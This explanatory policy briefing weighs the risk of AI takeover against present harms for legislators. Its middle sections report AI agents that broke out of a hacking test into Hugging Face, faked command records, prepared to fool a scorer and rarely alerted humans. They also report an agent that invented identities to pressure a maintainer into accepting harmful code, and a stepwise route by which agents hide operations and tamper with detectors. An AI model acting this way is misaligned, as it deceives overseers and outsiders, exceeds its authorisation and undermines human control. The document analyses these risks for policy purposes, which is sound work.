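"AI will take over" is too large a claim to check all at once. Capability, propensity and opportunity, the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control, give the first three of five smaller questions that evidence can bear on:

- Could a system do it? It would have to hack, deceive and keep a plan going for a long time against people who resist. Tests of ability help here.
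- Would it tend to? The evidence is how systems behave when they have a choice.
- Would it have the access? This depends on which computers, money and weapons people connect to AI agents, and on what agents can reach without permission.
- Could people stop it? Real incidents and rehearsals are the best guide.
- How soon? A danger that is thirty years away calls for different laws from one that might arrive next spring.

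Two advisers can give fairly similar answers to these questions and still reach very different conclusions. The figures below are invented and cover the next twenty years.

| Question | Sceptical adviser | Worried adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Could some system do it? | 30% | 80% |
| If so, would one try? | 10% | 50% |
| If so, would it have the access? | 30% | 90% |
| If so, would people fail to stop it? | 10% | 50% |
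| Chance of takeover (all four multiplied) | 0.09% | 18% |

The two advisers' answers differ by no more than a factor of five at any step, but their final figures differ by a factor of 200. A legislator who asks for the steps, and not just the final figure, can see where the advisers disagree and which new facts might change either one's estimate.

An adviser has to estimate each percentage as if the answers above it were "yes". A system capable of taking over would be much harder to stop than the agents of 2026, so basing the last row on recent incidents will make the total too low.

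### Why some experts think the fear is exaggerated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that people confuse capability with power. A very capable system controls little unless people and institutions let it, and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paper clips destroys the world to make as many as possible. They reply that a system with so little sense would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one.

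Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend, from control, which means limiting the damage if it does not. Control includes monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, and engineers already use such methods on other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. They warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

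In slides summarising *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects "over decades" and says of preparations for catastrophe that "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to give probabilities. This limits what a defence ministry can conclude from their forecast, because someone who expects the median future to be uneventful may still think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

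Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, today's models will not become able to outwit humanity, however much companies spend on them. His argument does not rule out that a different design could, and it offers little reassurance about attacks that need less than human-level intelligence.

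Rodney Brooks's complaint that people use one word, "AI", for very different machines also applies to claims about AI escaping human control. A warning about "AI" can shift from existing chatbots to a hypothetical superintelligence, and listeners may find the superintelligence as credible as the chatbots.

A briefer who lists Gary Marcus simply as a sceptic would misrepresent him. He often criticises AI hype, but he does not conclude that governments can relax. After the attack on Hugging Face, he called for the industry to slow down or pause, and for the law to hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

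### Why others think the danger is near

Hinton's argument concerns propensity, meaning what an AI would tend to do. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that a capable AI agent will quickly acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, because both help with almost any other goal, so nobody has to program it to want power. For example, an agent told to finish a project can't finish it if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with two computers than with one.

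The same worry led Bengio and other co-authors to argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the main danger lies in building systems that pursue goals in the world. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. This position is more specific than "stop AI", and a research funder could act on it.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, emphasised the speed of AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic sells the technology he warns about, so a listener should check his claim about self-improvement against evidence.

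Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has described the most concrete route to a takeover. Her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) starts inside an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers.
2. They tamper with the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. Newer and more capable models join, and help to hide and expand it.
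4. The company hands more of its work to these agents, until they control how it develops future AI.
5. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on the company's systems, which gives the agents a way to seize physical power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by the end of February 2027, six months after she wrote her essay. She does not predict a takeover by then, but readers thought she did, and she expanded the passage three days later.

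Cotra's essay directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor. Hospitals and armies may well adopt AI slowly, but AI companies do not, and they give their agents valuable computers and the next model's code to work on. In Cotra's account, the process can begin without anyone entrusting a power grid to AI. Her later steps are much less certain than the first, because each assumes that a company and its government either fail to notice or notice and carry on.

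The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six theses held by the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, including that adoption will be slow, that progress faces strict "speed limits", and that control is enough without alignment. The last is probably the most important for officials, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control if alignment fails. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether companies will apply good controls and whether those controls will keep working as the systems improve.

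People who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy. Writing in Fortune in March 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger demanded a global shutdown of advanced AI development and suggested prosecuting people who build systems that could go rogue and kill. Amodei would slow development but continue it. A legislator can accept that the risk is serious without supporting either policy.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

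In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used in the required way.

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But once the attack had begun, more than 90% of the 533 agents then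 active on the message board joined it.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours they found a general way to work out the hidden data without using the specified flaw. Their written reasoning shows that they then prepared for an automatic scorer, which they expected to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They set out to deceive this scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

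METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

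About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes that METR noticed were small and obvious tests, but it may have missed subtler ones. The agents wrote a great deal about fooling the scorer and very little about fooling people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a typical example of the worst deception of people that the investigators found: a harmful software change with a misleading description.

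METR acknowledges limits to these findings. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove confidential details, although METR says its report flags any important removals. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training.

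One commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators of AI incidents to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

### How people stopped it, and how late

The record on human control is mixed. The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion formed in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal software store. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and wiped the store two days later. It restarted testing on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had built a new message board.

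The attack then lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them, but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Several of those agents found that their stolen passwords no longer worked and waited or told the others. Agents within OpenAI continued to break into the company's own infrastructure after that date.

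OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses for public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, and METR also thinks that filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the actions. But OpenAI had turned these filters off for the test.

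The slow response was partly expected. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI company. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response in those exercises lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

### The UK institute's runs and OpenAI's shelved model

Later the same month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

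The overall rate of 8% hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions behind the 21% figure came from one long effort by a single agent, which left public instructions that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the figure does not mean that Mythos 5 misbehaves one time in five.

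AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. The agents did not break out of their test environment. A mistake in the instructions sometimes led an agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, but AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had not previously thought this necessary. AISI is still unsure when the agents, in their reasoning, treated the targets as real and when they treated them as part of an exercise. It found no resulting harm.

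AISI's staff ended the runs within an hour of the first alarm, which is much better than OpenAI managed. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and the alarm came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. A second testing organisation also reported cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Some of the attempts across the two sets of tests succeeded.

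In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in the company's own tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A worried observer will see that the problem persisted in a newer model after two months of public attention. A sceptic can answer that the company tested for the problem, found it and gave up a launch because of it, which is how control is meant to work. A briefer would need to know how often the model strayed, and under what conditions, to say more about its propensity to do so. The decision covered one release and did not end work on the Astra models, since AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

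### What each side infers

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices could have prevented it entirely. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look extremely powerful. The facts support much of this, since OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a software store and restarted the tests soon after one of them had taken control of it.

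The agents' behaviour still matters despite the bad engineering, because hundreds of them tried to get past the security measures. Even CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Khlaaf's and Cotra's explanations would lead a legislator to some of the same rules, including security standards for the computers on which companies test their models.

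In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus takes some comfort in the fact that the system did not set itself a goal or develop a motive, and was "just trying to cheat on a test". He wrote this in July, before METR's review. His point about the goal still holds, but the review weakens his remark that the system was following instructions. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that they were going beyond their instructions.

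Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR likewise describes an agent that held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Hinton's supporters can reply that they never argued that agents would want to do damage. They expect an agent to seek access because access is useful, and METR's agents did collect passwords and administrator rights to pass a test. The incident is reasonable evidence for that part of Hinton's theory, but much weaker evidence for his claim that agents will try to stay alive, because some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs.

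Cotra judged that the attack was "more than 50% of the way" from the misbehaviour of early 2026 to a full takeover. This is her personal impression, and it is hard to say how that distance should be measured. She considers how many agents there were, how much they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how deceptive they were. The agents would be near the start if the measure were control over money, factories or weapons, since they gained none of these.

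The agents also never copied themselves out of OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", but notes that the models' parameters, the numbers that make them work, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could therefore have ended it at any time by switching those computers off. A model running on hardware its developer does not control would be a different problem, and neither the OpenAI nor the AISI incident is an example of that.

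Both incidents happened during hacking tests with filters switched off, which are a small and unusual part of AI use. They show that such behaviour is possible and that several safeguards failed at once. Nobody can use them to calculate how often an office assistant with its normal safeguards would do something similar.

### Do the tests exaggerate intent?

Before 2026, most evidence about AI turning against people came from staged tests. Researchers would place a model in an invented situation, such as one where it learns that its developers plan to replace it, and report what it did. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They wrote that the ape researchers had credited animals with human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

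Herbert Terrace led one of the best-known projects to teach sign language to an ape, a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first thought that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the recordings, he concluded that Nim had mostly copied or responded to his teachers' signs. Nim had made the signs, but Terrace's first explanation of them was wrong. Similarly, a model that writes a threatening email in a staged test may have done so because the story it was given led up to one. If so, we can learn little from the test about what the model would do in real use.

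The 2026 incidents answer part of this objection. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI had designed a scenario to provoke deception, and the agents tried to deceive real people. AISI, where Summerfield and his co-authors work, said its own case was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear this clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world". The 1,300 transcripts are also too many to dismiss as an anecdote.

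Another reply is that intent matters little. This is persuasive for judging harm, since a hospital whose computers stop working is in the same trouble whether or not the agent responsible "wanted" anything. But predicting when the behaviour will happen again requires knowing why it happened. Better tasks would help if the agents attacked Hugging Face because their tasks were impossible, but would only hide the problem if training had taught them to pass tests by any available means.

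Staged tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Some models can now tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported, and may behave better when they detect a test.

Summerfield's warning still applies to how people describe the new cases. In an article published by her university, VUB in Brussels, Professor Ann Dooms criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for presenting the agents as three successive "AI civilisations" with secret messages and self-sacrifice. Cotra writes of "peer altruism". The agents used such words in their reasoning, and they gave up their own chances of passing to get information for the others. However, a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained these agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents that follow this training, and treat a message from another agent as an instruction, might write and do the same things without anything like altruism.

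Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. Researchers could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, or forbid deception in half the runs, and then compare rates of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. Until somebody does this work, a briefer can safely describe what the agents did but should attribute any claim about their motives to whoever made it.

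### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from differing views on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, which the 2009 AAAI panel doubted. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a danger that looks decades away might arrive within a few years and leave legislators little time to respond.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research its model Claude "leads". In September 2026 the company reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic was assessing its own research and used its own models to rate it, both of which could bias the figure. The company also measured the pace of progress and found no sustained doubling.

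The two findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f).

With f at 26%, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, so the pace would rise by only 35% even if Claude's share of the research took no time. Doubling the pace would require a share of 50%. The calculation is crude, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time. But it explains why Claude can take over a quarter of the research without an obvious large improvement in results.

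The slow start is only limited reassurance, because the formula gives a factor of 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. If Claude's share grew by another 25 percentage points in the six months after August, it would pass half in February 2027. If progress were still running at its old pace then, the sceptics' case would be considerably stronger.

An explosion needs a feedback loop rather than a one-time gain. Each improvement in AI has to make the next one easier to achieve, a process Cunningham and colleagues studied in September 2026. Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster, which leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain levels off at a little over 20%. If the first 10% leads instead to 11%, and that to 12.1%, the gains keep growing until something runs out, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments. An explosion therefore depends on the size of each gain relative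 to the one before, which the share of work that is automated does not measure.

Amodei's statement that self-improvement is "starting to happen" is defensible if it means that AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic's measurements do not support the stronger claim that an explosion has begun, but they cannot rule it out, because they cover only six months and AI's share was close to zero at the start. Nearly all the current figures come from the companies themselves, so a funder who wants to know more could pay for outside measurements of research speed at several of them.

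### Observations that should change people's minds

Before a briefing, it is useful to ask people on both sides of the takeover question what evidence would make them more worried and what would make them less so. If no result would change a person's view, that view isn't based on evidence. Some analysts have begun to write down warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology defines warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control).

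A year without reported incidents is reassuring only if someone was looking for them. Cotra fears that future agents will be better at hiding, and OpenAI needed a week to trace an attack whose participants made little effort to hide from people, so several entries in the right-hand column require an outside check. A single observation should rarely move anyone from one column to the other. Observations of real systems under normal safeguards deserve the most weight.

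| Question | The fear becomes more credible if | The fear becomes less credible if |
|---|---|---|
| Could a system do it? | An agent stays hidden for weeks in a network that a skilled security team is defending | Several generations of stronger models fail against such a team |
| Would it tend to? | Agents deceive people or resist shutdown even when the task is solvable and the instructions forbid it | The rate of unsanctioned actions falls from model to model in controlled tests, including tests that models do not recognise |
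| Would it have the access? | A model copies its parameters to computers outside its developer's control, or companies let agents change their own monitoring | Companies isolate their agents, and outside experts try to break the isolation and fail |
| Could people stop it? | An agent continues after its developer has tried to shut it down, or an outsider discovers it first again | Developers repeatedly detect and end unsanctioned activity within minutes, with their logs open to investigators |
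| How soon? | Investigators find a hidden operation by agents inside an AI company by the end of February 2027, as Cotra thinks possible | Independent investigators search the leading companies after that date and find neither an operation nor a model able to run one |
| Is AI research feeding on itself? | The pace of progress doubles, stays doubled, and rises again as AI does more of the research | AI leads well over half the research and the pace hardly changes |

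## Weighing present harms against the fear of takeover

Since 2023, critics of doomsday warnings have argued that talk of an AI takeover distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The editors of Nature took this view in June 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (risks to humanity's survival) "are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too much of the research behind AI policy comes from company laboratories or from academic groups that depend on industry money. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

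The distraction argument depends on three claims: that attention and money for AI's dangers are limited, that talk of takeover takes some of both away from present harms, and that present harms deserve them more. Nobody seriously disputes that attention is limited. The second claim is less certain, because an hour spent on takeover might replace an hour on road repairs, and a legislator who becomes alarmed about takeover may also take more interest in AI fraud. Researchers can test whether that happens. The third claim depends on how likely and how bad each danger is.

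### Five harms to cover

Good totals for present harms are rare. The five below overlap with the nearer-term risks that Dietterich and Horvitz listed in 2015, and each should be read with its caveat.

**Errors by unreliable systems.** Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court papers citing cases that an AI system invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents, which held more than 500 by November 2025. His count doesn't give an error rate, because he can list only the inventions somebody noticed and nobody knows how many court papers AI helped to write. A wrong answer about a patient's symptoms or a family's right to a benefit may leave no public record.

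**Fraud and sexual deepfakes.** The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The total includes images of people in swimwear, and it counts images rather than victims. Fraud is harder to count, because someone who sends money after a phone call often cannot tell whether the voice was cloned.

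In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, but outsiders could not check that estimate. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

**Biased decisions.** In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put different names on the same CVs and had three AI models rank them. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. This was a laboratory study of models that anyone can download, and an employer's system may behave differently. The direction of the bias can also change. In 2025 David Rozado asked 22 chatbot models to choose between equally qualified men and women, and they chose the woman about 57% of the time.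 A briefer can safely say that names and sex affect some systems' choices, but would need a test of the particular system to say whom it disadvantages.

**Effects on young workers.** Researchers disagree most about jobs. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", so quoting the 19% as proof of mass unemployment misuses it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records, found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by 2024. Both findings could be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of its existing employees, and because the Danish data are two years older.

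### What doomsday headlines do to public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

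Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, either about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. Not every experiment included all three measures.

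The doomsday headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. People still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

One result favoured the distraction argument. In the May experiment, doomsday headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once, which makes chance findings more likely. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On its own, this experiment would not have been enough to conclude that doomsday headlines do not distract.

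The June experiment was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from each category. It found a rise of 0.11 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval calculated from those figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as the one in May is unlikely. But the June experiment had no British participants, and the headlines may affect people in the two countries differently.

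A participant using a rating scale can also give every danger a ten, but a committee chair with one free slot for a hearing, or a funder with one budget, has to set priorities. The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a minister may hear the same warning from colleagues, lobbyists and newspapers for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

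Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written one of the 2023 attacks on the extinction statement, said after the study appeared that he had been wrong to think that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that Hoes and Gilardi had studied the opinions of individuals, not the work of campaigners who influence policy, but said he had not seen distraction among campaigners either. He thought that groups worried about catastrophe and groups worried about bias had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

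### Attention in the press and in government

President Biden's order on AI, signed five months after the extinction statement, supports Narayanan's view because it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. The international summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park later that week fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to human survival. The organisers said beforehand that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

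Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. These grants cannot show how much the foundation would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they rule out the worst fear, that funders would abandon these groups at once.

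Takeover gets little attention in news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted reporting from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks, such as economic and political damage, were the most covered, while existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of environmental ones. The sample was in English and included no Latin American outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focus more than academics do on tangible harm to society.

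*Regulating AI* (2026) provides the closest evidence on legislators. It compares reports by US state committees with research on how people use computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the relevant research papers. AI that pursues its own goals appeared in 48% of the papers and in none of the committee reports, so state legislators had not let takeover crowd out other subjects. The distraction argument could still hold for a legislature that becomes seriously alarmed about takeover, because these reports don't show what happens when a committee takes up the subject.

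Federal documents neglect several present harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) finds that documents active between January 2020 and January 2026 cover security and robustness more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. Finance, healthcare and social assistance get relatively little attention, although experts rated them highly vulnerable. The documents also give little coverage to emerging risks, so it is hard to attribute the neglect to fear of takeover. Most documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences.

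Some researchers still think the distraction is real. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts their argument with Hoes and Gilardi's result and concludes that the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remains an open question. A researcher could help answer it by randomly assigning different briefings to legislators' staff and recording what each office then works on.

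### What moves people, and what informs them

Campaigners have a different reason for saying less about extinction, which is that warning of it does not get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both want stronger public pressure for AI rules, and from the agency Blue State. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

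Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The method measures only relative preference, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. A single badly worded message can also lower a theme's average. Mental health, for example, would have averaged about zero without one line about an AI therapist that did very poorly.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. These are established findings in psychology, but the message test did not show which of them, if any, explains its result.

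A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, found a different order. The lab tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 people, as it explains in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Extinction came last in both countries, but jobs came first only in the American test, which had no environmental theme.

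Second-hand figures on this subject need checking. The same post reports a Seismic finding that public concern about losing control of AI halved in two years, from 67% to 36%, but Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls. The gap may be due to different questions, and a briefer who cannot find the original wording should use neither figure.

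Concern about takeover may also have risen since those tests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the American messaging firm held in July and August. In July, the firm cited warnings from the heads of AI companies to argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and conservatives were unconvinced. In August, it replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, Engagious found that people in the July groups supported specific measures such as incident reporting whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

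A message can be persuasive without being accurate. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that, of several stories tested about AI risk, the most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was invented, while the others came from the news. After a Harvard talk on existential risk, the audience's median estimate of the danger from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but nobody can say whether the new estimate was more accurate. A briefer can use such research to choose an opening example, but not to decide how much time a risk deserves, because people's willingness to sign a petition about a risk doesn't measure how serious it is.

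### Incidents that belong in both categories

In 2024, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments treated existential and immediate risks as separate matters. That was reasonable when most evidence about loss of control came from theory and staged tests, but the agent incidents of 2026 belong in both categories. Hugging Face suffered an immediate harm when intruders broke into its systems and it had to lock them out. The intruders were agents that had gone beyond what their developer authorised, so the break-in is also evidence about control. In AISI's test, an agent invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, which deceived a real person and showed what such agents may do when nobody is watching closely.

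Present harm can also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued, before ChatGPT existed, that AI systems could already affect other known threats to humanity's survival. For instance, a public that no longer believes any video would be harder to warn during a pandemic.

Many remedies apply to both present harms and the risk of takeover. A law that makes companies report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that harms a child and an agent that breaks into a hospital. Other remedies apply to only one. A legislator can learn almost nothing from an audit of a hiring tool about whether an agent will stay within its permissions. Remedies can also conflict. Publishing a model's parameters lets outside researchers look for bias, but it also lets criminals remove the model's safeguards. A briefer should point out such conflicts,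 because a legislator who has heard only that "both matter" will not expect to have to choose.

### Dividing an hour

Suppose a briefer has an hour with a state legislature's technology committee. If the introduction takes five minutes and questions take fifteen, the briefer has forty minutes to divide between present harms and the fear of takeover.

1. Write each risk as an event that could affect this audience within five years. "Residents lose savings to cloned voices" is usable, and "AI misuse" is too vague to score.
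2. Score its severity: 1 if victims can mostly recover, 2 if it ruins lives or stops essential services, 3 if it could kill very many people or nobody could reverse it.
3. Score its likelihood: 1 if most experts think it improbable within the five years, 2 if they are divided, 3 if it is already happening.
4. Score the evidence: 1 for argument alone or studies that conflict, 2 for tests and a few incidents, 3 for many documented cases.
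5. Score what the audience can do: 0 for nothing, 1 for asking questions, 2 for acting together with others, 3 for acting alone within a year.
6. Add the first three scores, multiply by the fourth, and divide the forty minutes in proportion.

Multiplying the scores removes any topic that the audience can do nothing about. The scores below are one briefer's judgement, and a colleague should score the same list independently before the two compare results.

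| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence | Action | Total | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in courts, medicine and public services | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| Biased decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
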